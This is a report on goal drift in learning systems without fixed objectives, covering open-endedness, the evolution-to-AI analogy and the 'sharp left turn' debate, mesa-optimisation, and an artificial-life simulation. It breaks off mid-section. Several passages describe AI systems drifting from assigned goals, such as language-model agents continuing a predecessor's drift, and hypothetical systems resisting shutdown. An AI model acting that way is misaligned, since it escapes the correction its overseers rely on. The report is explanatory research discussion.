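# Goal drift in learning systems without a fixed objective

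## What a fixed objective does, and what drift means without one

Goal drift is a change in what a system pursues, over time or over generations, that nobody chose. A software agent may gradually shift from the task its owner gave it to a different one. A population of simulated organisms may come to seek things its ancestors ignored. Researchers in machine learning, artificial life and evolutionary biology have studied such changes, and they use "drift" to mean several different things. This report covers drift in learning systems without a fixed objective, where the usual explanation of why a system keeps its aims does not apply.

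A fixed objective is an unchanging measure of success used to score every version of a system during training. Most machine learning relies on one. An engineer who wants a program to spot tumours in X-rays picks a number, such as the share of images the program classifies correctly. A training procedure then raises that number by adjusting the program's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. Other systems work differently. Some keep a candidate because it behaves unlike earlier ones, which researchers call novelty search; some set their own exercises, edit their own code or evolve as populations. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls the engineer's approach directed search and contrasts it with open-ended search, in which a designer sets up the conditions for a creative process, often an evolving population, and hopes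 that some of its many products will be valuable.

### What a fixed measure holds in place

A measure that never changes makes versions comparable. If Tuesday's program scores 91 per cent and Wednesday's scores 93, the later one is better by the only standard in use. Training on a fixed measure also tends to reverse random parameter changes that lower the score. A fixed measure helps outsiders predict behaviour too. In *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that when the reward function in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) stays fixed, an observer can expect high-reward behaviour to be more likely than low-reward behaviour. They argue that open-ended systems lack such a stabilising objective.

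A fixed objective can still be a bad one. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers reward it for collecting dirt, and which learns to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. The objective was wrong from the start and did not change, so this is not goal drift.

A fixed objective also constrains only what it measures. The best-studied example is representational drift, which *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines as a lasting change in a network's internal representation of a task with no change in performance on it. One cause is the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which estimates each adjustment from a small random sample of the data. According to *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), that noise keeps changing a network's parameters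 after the error has reached its minimum. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) explains how this can happen in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network. Many different parameter settings compute exactly the same function, so the network can move among them without changing its score. A decoder trained to read the network's internal state before these changes soon fails, although the network still performs the same task.

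These results concern internal codes, so they do not show that a trained system's aims drift, but they do suggest how that could happen. If two aims earn the same score on everything in training, the score does not keep the system from switching between them. The results are also a reason for caution about detecting goal drift by looking inside a network, since much internal change does not affect behaviour.

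### Three levels of incentive

Anyone who claims that a goal has drifted needs to say which goal. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels, adapting earlier work on AI safety. The *ideal objective* is what the designer wants from the whole process, including safety. The *explicit incentive* is the pressure that determines what the process keeps. The *agent incentive* is the goal of an individual agent produced by the process.

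An experimenter might try to create general machine intelligence by imitating biological evolution. The ideal objective is an intelligence that is useful and harms nobody. The program, however, simulates a world in which digital organisms copy themselves, and those that survive long enough leave descendants. The explicit incentive is therefore to survive and reproduce, and the program has no measure of intelligence or harm. If the organisms need energy and some of them can learn, lineages whose members find energy rewarding will do well. After many generations, an organism may pursue energy for its own sake, much as people eat because they are hungry rather than in order to have children. This pursuit is the agent incentive, and the organism can have it without representing reproduction or the experimenter's objective.

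A designer using directed search can usually turn the ideal objective straight into an explicit incentive. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the incentive in open-ended search is closer to a speculative hypothesis about which creative forces will lead to the desired result. They compare the designer to an economic regulator or a research funding organisation, which sets the rules but does not specify the product.

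Drift requires a change in one of the levels, so a mismatch that was there from the start, as with the vacuum cleaner, is not drift. If energy becomes plentiful in the digital world and an organism goes on hoarding it, the organism's surroundings have changed but its agent incentive has not. If its descendants a thousand generations later hoard something else, the agent incentive has drifted, even though the experimenter's rule, "survive and copy", has not changed. The explicit incentive can also drift, for instance when a system sets its own tasks or rewrites the code that scores it.

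Whether such movement is bad is a separate question. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including love and justice, depends on people having departed from evolution's explicit incentive, and that a similar departure may be desirable in artificial agents. Their argument shows that a departure can be good, but it gives no reason to expect that the next one will be, and they don't claim that it does. They think the prospects depend partly on whether moral claims are objectively true, which philosophers still dispute. If they are, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same ones.

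### Open-endedness, and why values do not appear in it

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gave a formal definition to "open-ended", which had long been a loose term. Under this definition, a system is open-ended from the perspective of an observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. Artifacts might be aircraft designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer sees them in order and maintains a statistical model that predicts the later ones. Here ℓ(t, T) denotes the observer's error in predicting the artifact of time T after seeing everything up to time t, and E denotes the average over chance.

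The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if, for every T and all earlier times t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays the same and the history grows, and a longer history always makes the artifact easier to predict.

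A television that shows random noise does not meet the definition of open-endedness, because once the observer learns the statistics of the noise, it is no longer novel. Repeatedly switching to an arbitrary new channel of noise would make it novel again but not learnable, because past channels carry no information about the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from it, or for a vastly superior intelligence, which would find nothing new in it.

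The inequalities contain terms for artifacts, times and prediction errors, but none for what the system pursues or whether its products help or harm anyone. The observer's choice of ℓ introduces a preference, but only about which features are worth predicting. A laboratory that produced increasingly ingenious poisons could satisfy both conditions as well as one that produced medicines. Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition, but to express misalignment in the same notation they have to add a separate quantity for distance from human values, which they acknowledge is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". This quantity lets them state formally why a safety certificate issued once may lapse as the system changes.

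The definition does not imply that goals drift, either. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players of Go. Its successive versions found moves that surprised experts and taught them something. Yet its goal was always to win at Go, under rules that never changed, so the goal was easy to predict even though the moves were not. This is hard to reconcile with Sheth and colleagues' statement that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicitly specified objective. Many do not, but the definition does not require this. Knowing that a system is open-ended is therefore little help in predicting whether its goals will drift.

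### Three changes that share one name

Random drift is the accumulation of small changes with no preferred direction. Biologists call it neutral drift when the changing trait is inherited and selection neither favours nor opposes it. The evidence for random drift is that copies of the same system end up in different places. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a suitable experiment: run an open-ended search for a fixed interval, fork it into independent runs with different random seeds, and measure how far the runs diverge. If the runs' goals scatter around the common starting point, and the scatter widens with time, chance is enough to explain the drift.

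Directional drift occurs when selection favours some goals over others, so that the average moves. In the forking experiment, the runs would move the same way. Often there is only one history to examine, but palaeontologists have a test that can be used in that case. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a study of explanations of human evolution, treats a series of fossils as a sequence of steps. The series is directional if the mean step differs from zero, however small the steps are, so large steps that cancel out don't make it directional. The test is whether a model with a direction fits the series better than an unbiased random walk or stasis (no lasting change). A weak bias looks like noise until the series is long enough to show a trend.

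Slow drift in a noisy system is hard to detect early. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) finds that the mean step is often easy to estimate, except where it is small compared with the variance of the steps, as it is in slow, noisy drift. A consistent direction does not prove selection, because the process that generates variation may favor one direction. To show that selection caused the direction, an experimenter has to change what the process rewards and see whether the direction changes too. Change also does not always mean a trend. *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports that sustained directional change is the least frequent pattern in the fossil record. This finding concerns the traits of species rather than goals, so it is only a caution.

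A system's behaviour can also change while its goal stays the same, because it has learned a better method, its circumstances have changed, or it has lost a piece of information. This is not goal drift, though it can look identical from outside. For example, an agent that raises money to build a hospital looks for some time like an agent whose goal is money. Here, money is an instrumental goal, which serves the true objective but is distinct from it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns that an agent may mistake an instrumental goal for its true objective.

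If an agent raises money in order to build something, a natural test for drift is to give it the money and see whether it starts building. If it keeps raising funds, the means has become an end, a failure known as intrinsification. Arike and colleagues (2025) come close to this test in *Technical Report*, an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents. They measure drift as a behavioural tendency to deviate from a baseline, either when the agent's surroundings contain competing goals or after it has pursued another goal as a means.

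Another test is to remind the agent of its original instruction. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) distinguish between context drift, the loss or corruption of information in the text a model is working from, and alignment drift, a departure from intended policies or values. If the reminder brings the old behaviour back, the agent had probably lost the instruction but kept its disposition to follow it.

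In language models, goals are hard to separate from behaviour. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports that recent models in a simulated hedge fund kept to their assigned goal of making profits, even under pressure. But when the experimenters first gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the same models often continued the drift instead of correcting it. Only the text given to the model differed, so whether its goal changed depends on whether we define the goal by the parameters alone or by the parameters and that text together. For a deployed agent, the second definition is more useful because both the parameters and the text determine what it does next.

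### What an anchor does

An anchor is anything that pushes a system's goals back when they move away from a reference point. It can be a fixed objective, a human reviewer, or a rule that the system cannot edit. Even a weak anchor makes a large difference, as a small model shows.

Let a number v stand for how strongly a system values something, and let it start at a reference value of zero. At each step chance adds a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation σ of 0.01. Without an anchor,

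v(next) = v(now) + noise.

With an anchor that removes 1 per cent of the distance to the reference at each step,

v(next) = 0.99 × v(now) + noise.

Vamoș, Şoltuz and Crăciun (2007), in *Order 1 autoregressive process of finite length*, derive the spread of v, its standard deviation over many runs, with and without a pull. Without a pull, the variances of the steps add up, so after t steps the variance is tσ² and the spread is σ√t. After 10,000 steps the spread is 0.01 × 100, or 1.0. With the pull, each step multiplies the existing variance by 0.99², or 0.9801, and adds σ². The variance stops growing when each step removes as much as it adds, at σ²/(1 − 0.9801), or about 0.005, and the spread settles near 0.07.

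The model extends easily to directional drift. Let selection add a constant 0.001 at each step, a tenth of the typical random change.

| Steps | Spread, no anchor | Spread, 1% anchor | Average shift, no anchor | Average shift, 1% anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.071 | 1.0 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.071 | 10.0 | 0.100 |

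After ten steps, the anchored and unanchored systems are almost indistinguishable, and noise hides the push in both. After 10,000 steps, the unanchored system has moved ten times as far as chance would typically carry it. The anchor holds v at the point where its pull balances the push, which here is 0.1 from the reference. A push twice as strong would double that distance. This all assumes that the reference stays fixed, because if it moves, the pull makes v follow it.

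The model is an illustration. Real goals are not single numbers, and there may be no obvious way to measure the distance between two of them. A real corrective force also may not grow with that distance as it does in the model. An agent that has drifted far might resist correction.

Still, Dongre and colleagues found something like a restoring force. They compared three open-weight language models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which kept the user's original goal in view. At each turn of a conversation, they used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's next-word predictions departed from the reference model's. They then tested whether a large divergence tended to shrink at the following turn, as it would under a restoring force. Divergence levelled off, although it was commonly expected to keep growing. For one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, reminders of the goal lowered the estimated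 resting level from 20.4 to 17.6.

However, the conversations were short (eight turns in the controlled task), and it is easiest to see a pull that isn't there in short records. Evolutionary biologists have had this problem with the same two models. In *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015) simulated traits that evolved by a pure random walk, then applied the standard statistical test for a pull towards an optimum. With 25 species, the test wrongly detected a pull in roughly 9 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the shape of the family tree, where 5 per cent would be acceptable. Very small measurement errors also distorted the results. The finding of Dongre and colleagues is therefore encouraging about context drift in brief exchanges, but it is little evidence about values over thousands of steps.

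Anchors can also impair learning. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) studied networks that learn one task after another. Anchoring the internal representation of the first task reduced drift but made the networks worse at acquiring new tasks. If anchoring goals had the same effect, it would be a serious drawback for an open-ended system, whose whole purpose is to keep acquiring new things.

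### How much is fixed

"No fixed objective" is a matter of degree, because most real systems fix something. AlphaGo's rules and winning condition stayed the same while its opponent, a version of itself, kept improving. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that must cross them. It has no final course to master, but its designers fixed the features a course can have. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once an agent can solve every possible terrain. They report that AdA, an agent which trains on a space of 25 billion task variants, began to run out of novelty after about a month. A language model trained once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended by their definition. Sheth and colleagues place today's agents with lasting memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended systems.

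For any system, then, the questions are what stays fixed, whether the system can change it, and whether it affects goals. A programming language or a memory limit may stay constant throughout a run without correcting drift in any goal. Other fixed elements constrain some goals but not others. The survival rule in the experimenter's digital world soon eliminates an organism that seeks out starvation, but it doesn't favour either an organism that helps its neighbours or one that eats them until one of the two leaves more descendants.

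## Human motives as a product of evolution

The experimenter's digital world is modeled on biological evolution, which also produced humans. Human wants are far better documented than those of any artificial agent, so writers on AI safety often turn to human evolution when they ask whether a learner's goals will stay close to the pressure that shaped them. They disagree sharply about what follows from this single case.

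### How wants came apart from reproduction

An inherited trait becomes more common when its carriers leave more descendants than their rivals, or help relatives with the same genes to do so. Biologists call the combined measure inclusive genetic fitness. An animal does not need to know about fitness for this to work. An ape eats because it is hungry and mates because mating feels good. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, points out that an ape could hardly do either in order to increase its fitness, because it cannot work out how a meal affects the number of descendants it leaves.

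Natural selection acted on what human ancestors wanted. Individuals who wanted sweet food, sex, company and the good opinion of others tended to leave more descendants, so those wants spread. Each want was a proxy that tracked reproduction well enough under the conditions of the time.

Then the conditions changed, largely because of what people did. Sugar became cheap, and contraception separated sex from having children. Ecoffet and colleagues note that obesity and drug addiction now kill more people in rich countries than starvation does. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute over the evolutionary analogy, adds social media, video games and artificial companions, which gratify old drives more directly than anything in the ancestral world did. The review also argues that people do not value fitness for its own sake, since if they did, they would bid their life savings to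 become sperm donors.

Less of this is goal drift than the usual account implies. The taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to soft drinks, but it is the same taste. Drift in the strict sense happened earlier, over the much longer period in which the inherited wants themselves changed. Something like it may also be happening within culture. The review mentions people who care intensely about their tattoos or the position of Jupiter, although these may be new objects of an old drive for status or belonging. It also mentions people who take drugs to suppress their appetite or sharpen their attention. This is not drift either, because they are changing their own drives on purpose.

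Not everyone accepts that the gap between human wants and reproduction is wide. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that human intelligence was an enormous success as measured by fitness. He adds that if intelligence regularly turned species away from reproduction, there should be traces of clever species that died out, such as the ruined cities of dinosaurs or early elephants. This inference is weak because high intelligence seems to be rare, so the missing ruins may only mean that few species came near it.

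His main point is better, but it addresses a different question. The size of the human population shows how well people's wants have served reproduction up to now, but what people will do when they get new options depends on the wants themselves. The evidence about those wants is mixed. Most countries have birth rates well below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, yet most people still want children. For anyone worried about how a capable agent will behave in new circumstances, its motives therefore matter more than its record.

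### From one case to a prediction

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) generalised the human case to trained systems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A training procedure searches through possible parameter settings for one that scores well. They call this procedure the base optimiser and its scoring standard the base objective. The search may find a program that itself searches, for instance by comparing plans and choosing the best. That program is a mesa-optimiser, and the standard by which it chooses is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores during training, because nobody writes it in directly.

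A product can be useful without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Most organisms are closer to the bottle cap, since they rely on responses that evolution has already selected. Human brains do search, and on this account evolution is the base optimiser that produced them. The base objective corresponds to the explicit incentive, and the mesa-objective to the agent incentive of an agent that plans.

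A program that learns to find its way through mazes can acquire a different aim from the one it was trained for. Suppose it earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the second program will still navigate efficiently, but it will go to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues, who give this example, call the problem pseudo-alignment.

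Human evolution shows that what happened in the red door example can also happen outside a toy example. A process can select for one thing over a very long time and produce highly capable agents that pursue something else. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than that. In a footnote they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An engineer cannot use an existence proof to estimate whether one trained system in two will diverge from its training objective, or one in a million.

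Soares expects that some AI system will begin to perform well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that the good behaviour its developers instilled will fail to carry over at the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His central analogy is human evolution. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes. Greater intelligence gave them better ways of getting what they already wanted. Clever people who are eager for more accurate beliefs are not similarly eager to replace the pleasure of a meal with a calculation about descendants.

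Besides the analogy, he argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training of almost any kind pulls a system towards competence. A mistaken belief leads to failed predictions, which correct it, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those of its designers.

This argument is serious and does not depend on human evolution, but it describes only what happens by default. Developers who notice bad behaviour and retrain the system supply the corrective pull that is otherwise missing. Soares replies that such corrections will prove shallow. A system may learn to accept being switched off in a hundred simulated games, yet still resist once it is capable enough to see that being switched off would defeat its other aims. He admits that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably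 continue to do so until it is too late. This also means that there has been little opportunity to prove his prediction wrong, and the human case cannot substitute for a test.

### Learning rules and learned values

The best-known objection, made in Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), is that the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution adjusted genes, not the contents of anyone's mind. Those genes set up a brain, its rules for learning and its system of reward, and each person then learned values from scratch over a lifetime. In the training of a neural network, by contrast, each step directly changes the parameters that produce the behaviour.

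Pope therefore sees an ancient forager and a modern city-dweller as two training runs of the same learning system on different data, not as one trained system in two environments. The difference in what they want is weak evidence of what happens when a single trained system is put in new circumstances, which is the case that worries people about AI. He calls the near-total mismatch between human values and genetic fitness an easily predicted result of two levels of optimisation, with nearly all the learning happening at the inner level.

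Pope explains the sudden growth in human abilities in the same way. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution takes a single step. In most species, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, but culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, Pope estimates, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Human abilities grew suddenly, he argues, because culture began to preserve some of the vast amount of learning that had been lost, and AI developers waste nothing on that scale.

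To repeat the human experience for the same reasons, he concludes, a developer would have to do several odd things together:

- build an obvious inner learner on purpose, with a training signal that makes no mention of human values;
- give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process;
- let it run with no supervision from outside.

Pope considers this absurd even for someone who cares only about performance. He cites Model Agnostic Meta Learning, which used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one. Later work removed almost all of the inner-loop computation and got about the same performance.

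*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that these conditions are far stricter than the danger requires. It argues that an inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately and it was not billions of times stronger, as long as it was strong enough in the areas that matter and supervision was ineffective. Reproduction, for example, still acts on human culture, as when celibate monastic movements limited their own growth, but culture now changes so quickly that this check has little effect. The reply also questions whether separate training runs are reassuring. If values depend on the details of the training data, and developers keep training more capable systems on new data by new methods, the results may be just as hard to foresee.

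The same reply makes a general point about evidence. If human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, and people had consciously devoted themselves to their genetic fitness, everyone would have counted that as good news about AI. What actually happened must therefore count as bad news, at least to some degree.

The inference is sound, but its effect may be tiny. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the goals of trained AI systems will diverge from their training objective, and would have lowered this to 20 per cent on finding that people care about fitness. The observer's possible later estimates, weighted by the probability of each finding, must average 50 per cent. If the observer was already 95 per cent sure that people would be indifferent to fitness, learning that they are raises the estimate only to about 51.6 per cent, because 0.95 × 51.6 + 0.05 × 20 is 50.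 If the observer thought indifference only 50 per cent likely, the estimate rises to 80 per cent. The strength of the human case as evidence therefore depends on how surprising it was. Pope thinks it was thoroughly predictable from the way evolution works, and anyone who agrees with him should barely change their estimate.

His explanation is much simpler than the history. Other animals also pass on more than genes, through imitation, parental teaching and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Human ancestors also gained fire, language and new ways of cooperating, and it is not clear that one blocked channel of transmission held everything back. This uncertainty about the mechanism makes it harder to say confidently that AI lacks it.

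*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, by contrast, mostly accepts Pope's complaint. It compares the human genome to the code that sets up a training run, and a human lifetime to the run itself. It then replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who works 100,000 years ago and wants people to have high genetic fitness. Ev cannot write fitness into their minds as a goal, so she gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Pleistocene Africa, where it works well, and then leaves. When she returns today, she finds people with ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception, none of which were present when she tested the design.

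Ev is in nearly the same position as a programmer who chooses a learning algorithm and a reward, so Pope's main disanalogy no longer applies. Her creations surprise her because they keep inventing things, and each invention gives them options that she never tested. People can generate ideas, select the ones that hold up and build on them without any obvious limit, and another 100,000 years of this would presumably surprise her more. The review therefore rejects Pope's view that there was a one-off jump when culture arrived.

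The review acknowledges an obvious weakness in the story. Ev went away, whereas a developer can watch a system while it runs, test it in a sandbox and step in. The story is a warning about long unsupervised operation, and how far it applies to a given system depends on how much its owners leave that system alone.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on training data. Pope, the leading critic of the evolutionary analogy, expects existing safety techniques to keep working through most improvements to AI, since changes such as a new architecture have little effect on values. He makes an exception for systems that keep refining their own training data, which is where he expects goal drift to come from if it occurs. This refinement, he writes, allows "strange feedback loops that could take an AI away from human-compatible values". He thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to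 act in a certain way mainly makes it act in similar ways in similar situations, but he is less sure about the long-term effects of training each model on the output of the last.

### When the system really is an evolving population

Pope's objection concerns large models that gradient descent trains towards a chosen objective. He says that a process which selects among learners, lets each one learn at length and then deletes it "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" once the learners could build on one another's progress. Some open-ended systems fit that description, such as artificial worlds where organisms inherit a learning rule, learn during their lives and die, with the more successful ones leaving more descendants.

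In such a world, much of the objection no longer applies. The designer has created inner learners on purpose, and the explicit incentive is survival, which doesn't refer to human values. Nobody steers an individual's learning, because the designer wants to see what emerges. Each organism starts afresh, so its learned wants can diverge from its inherited ones as its surroundings change, much as Pope describes for people.

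His point about scale still holds. Most artificial organisms do not make a billion updates in a lifetime, so there may not be much wasted learning to make a sudden leap possible. The objection also regains some force when offspring inherit what their parents learned, for example because the program copies a parent's parameters. Selection then acts directly on learned values, and culture is not needed to keep learning from being deleted between generations. Such a population might still drift, but through the gradual build-up of inherited changes rather than a sudden break like the one in humans.

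Sheth and colleagues call biological evolution a "canonical analogy" for misalignment in open-ended AI, and give the human fondness for sugar as their example of a proxy drive. The comparison is fair for a population of short-lived learners. But they are mainly concerned with agents built on language models, whose parameters come largely from gradient training on human text. The analogy fits those agents only partly, and Pope's complaint still applies to the underlying language model.

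The traits that evolution selects for keep changing, even though "survive and reproduce" sounds like a fixed objective. When soot blackened English cities, birds picked off the pale peppered moths and dark ones became common. When the air cleared, the pale ones recovered. A population's own evolution can also change which traits are useful. Bacteria that make both a poison and an antidote can kill off their competitors, but once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, and strains that stop making it do better. Without the poison, making the antidote wastes energy too, and once the antidote is gone, making the poison is an advantage again.

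If inherited goals were under this kind of selection, they could cycle indefinitely even if the selection rule never changed, because the rule would pull them towards a reference point that kept moving.

### Breeding, meddling and replay

People have intervened in evolution for thousands of years, and Ecoffet and colleagues collect examples for and against the idea that people can steer it. Breeding for docility turned wolves into dogs. Breeding worked faster in a 40-year fox-farm experiment reported by Lyudmila Trut, producing tame foxes in about 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues take this to show that an open-ended process can produce agents that respond very well to later shaping.

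The foxes bred for tameness are the most encouraging result in this part of the literature, because tameness is a disposition towards people, which is close to what a designer would want to control. But the breeder decides which animals reproduce and applies the same standard every generation. This amounts to adding a fixed objective at the end, so it is not open-ended search. The case suggests that the products of an undirected process can be steered if somebody takes over the selection, but it is not evidence that they will be gentle without that intervention. A fox that behaves well towards its keepers may also still have motives that the breeder never tested.

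Attempts to adjust a whole ecosystem have gone worse. An effort to increase honey production gave rise to "killer bees". Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were supposed to solve. A likely reason is that people who release toads cannot choose which ones breed afterwards or how other species respond. A designer who changes one incentive in an open-ended system and then lets it run has much the same problem.

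Steering would be easier if evolution tended to arrive at the same results. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay the tape of life from an early point, human-level intelligence would probably not appear again. Biologists cannot run that experiment, but they can approximate it by comparing places that were isolated for a long time, such as Australia, looking for adaptations that arose independently in separate lineages, and evolving populations in the laboratory. Blount, Lenski and Losos reviewed this work in 2018. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence as nuanced, with no straightforward conclusion. The forking experiment they propose for artificial systems was partly inspired by such work.

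Even if we knew how reliably evolution produces particular body plans or metabolisms, we would still not know how reliably it produces particular motives, which is the main question for goal drift. Separate lineages might repeatedly evolve similar limbs but quite different attitudes to strangers. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how inevitable it was that evolution would produce agents with moral values like ours, and which pressures would make that more or less likely. They suggest that evolutionary psychology and behavioural ecology might help, but they offer no answer.

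### Whether the departure was a good thing

Ecoffet and colleagues trace most of what has moral worth in human life to the divergence of human desires from reproduction, which has so far been treated here as a failure. In their account, reason first spread because it helped people survive and reproduce. People then used it to question where their desires came from and whether they deserved to be followed, and built cultures and institutions with goals other than reproduction. Creativity, virtue, intellectual and spiritual life, and a society that lets sentient beings flourish would all look like waste to anyone who organised the world purely to maximise reproduction.

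Ecoffet and colleagues contrast this with a standard worry in AI safety about a machine that turns the universe into paperclips because it was built to make them. Such a machine might fully understand that its task is trivial and carry on regardless. They accept that there are good philosophical grounds for thinking this possible, but argue that people have been able, at least to some degree, to turn away from the incentives that produced them. If open-ended search can produce agents with the same ability, binding every agent tightly to the incentive that produced it might prevent something valuable.

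The argument that human motives departed from evolution's incentive in a good direction relies on values, such as love and justice, that people hold because of that departure. Agents that had departed in another direction, towards cruelty or the endless hoarding of energy, could be equally satisfied with their own outcome.

One answer is that people reached their higher values by reflection, which is a better route than accident. But reflection starts from what an agent already wants, and an agent that began with different wants might reach different conclusions, unless there are moral facts that both could find. Overeating and drug addiction are also departures from reproductive fitness, just as much as justice is, and most people regret them by their own standards.

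When people build a learning system, they are in the position that evolution was in with human beings. This difference matters even to someone who judges by human values, as most people reasonably do. Evolution has no interests, and nobody was wronged when human beings stopped living for their genes. But the designers of an artificial population do have interests, which its agents might abandon as part of their drift.

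## Simulated organisms that inherit their goals: Ackley and Littman, 1991

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1991) describes an early simulation of organisms that inherited goals and learned from them during their lives. Those that reproduced passed the goals on with occasional mutations. Unlike human evolution, which happened once and left no direct record of anyone's motives, a simulation can be run many times, and an experimenter can inspect what each organism has inherited.

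### The world and its two networks

The organisms lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls to bump into. The program did not score their behavior or set their birth and death rates. Those rates resulted from what the organisms did, and Ackley and Littman treated them as things to observe. The organisms' incentive was therefore to survive and reproduce.

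Each organism had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the organism sensed and produced one number rating its situation. The organism inherited this network and kept it unchanged for life. The action network took in the same information and chose a move. The organism also inherited this network's starting weights (the strengths of its connections), but adjusted them by learning. The agent incentive thus had its own network, which is rare in real animals and in most artificial ones.

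The original paper omits many settings, including the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world with their own settings and published the code. Their grid is 100 by 100 cells, and an organism sees four cells in each of four directions. Of the 28 numbers it receives, 24 describe what is nearby, three give its health, its energy, and whether it is in a tree, and one is a constant.

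For example, a plant four cells to the north produces a signal of 0.5, which rises to 0.67 when the organism moves one cell closer. If the evaluation network has a positive weight on that signal, the evaluation rises, other things being equal. The program then adjusts the action network to make the same move more likely in similar circumstances. It repeats the adjustment up to 20 times, stopping early if the action network picks the same move when it chooses again. If the evaluation falls, the program makes the move less likely.

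If the weight on the plant signal is negative, the same procedure trains the organism to avoid food. Learning makes an organism better at pursuing its inherited goals, whether or not those goals help it survive.

### Learning, evolution and both together

Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both learning and evolution with populations that had only one of them, organisms with fixed random weights, and organisms that moved at random. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. The paper gives no confidence intervals or statistical tests for these comparisons.

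Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt Ackley and Littman's simulation and ran each kind of population 4,000 times. Each run ended when every organism had died or after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival, in steps | Runs that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
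| Evolution alone | 836.9 | 92 |

The first two rank in the same order as in the original. Adding evolution to learning improved results by about 6 per cent, which is small but well beyond what chance would explain with so many runs. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. A likely reason is that 2,000 steps leave little time for selection to improve anything, while an organism that cannot learn keeps the habits it was born with.

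How organisms represented their behaviour affected survival more than evolution did. When the researchers replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations that only learned survived about 74 steps longer than neural populations that both learned and evolved. Survival time is therefore a poor guide to the quality of inherited goals, since a population can last longer because its members are better at acting on mediocre goals.

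These runs are also far too short to show what happens to goals over many generations. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo note that the original paper reported its most interesting effects over more than 3 million steps, about 1,500 times their own limit.

### One population from success to extinction

To study those effects, Ackley and Littman followed one successful population until it died out, aiming to explain why it lasted so long and why it eventually failed. Their explanation for its long life involves the Baldwin effect, named after psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution without offspring inheriting what their parents had learned.

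At first, an organism inherits a liking for plants but no tendency to approach them, so it has to learn to approach them and may starve before it does. Occasionally, a mutation gives a newborn a slight tendency to approach plants without learning. That newborn eats sooner and is more likely to reproduce. Over many generations the tendency spreads and strengthens, until organisms approach plants from birth and no longer have to learn to.

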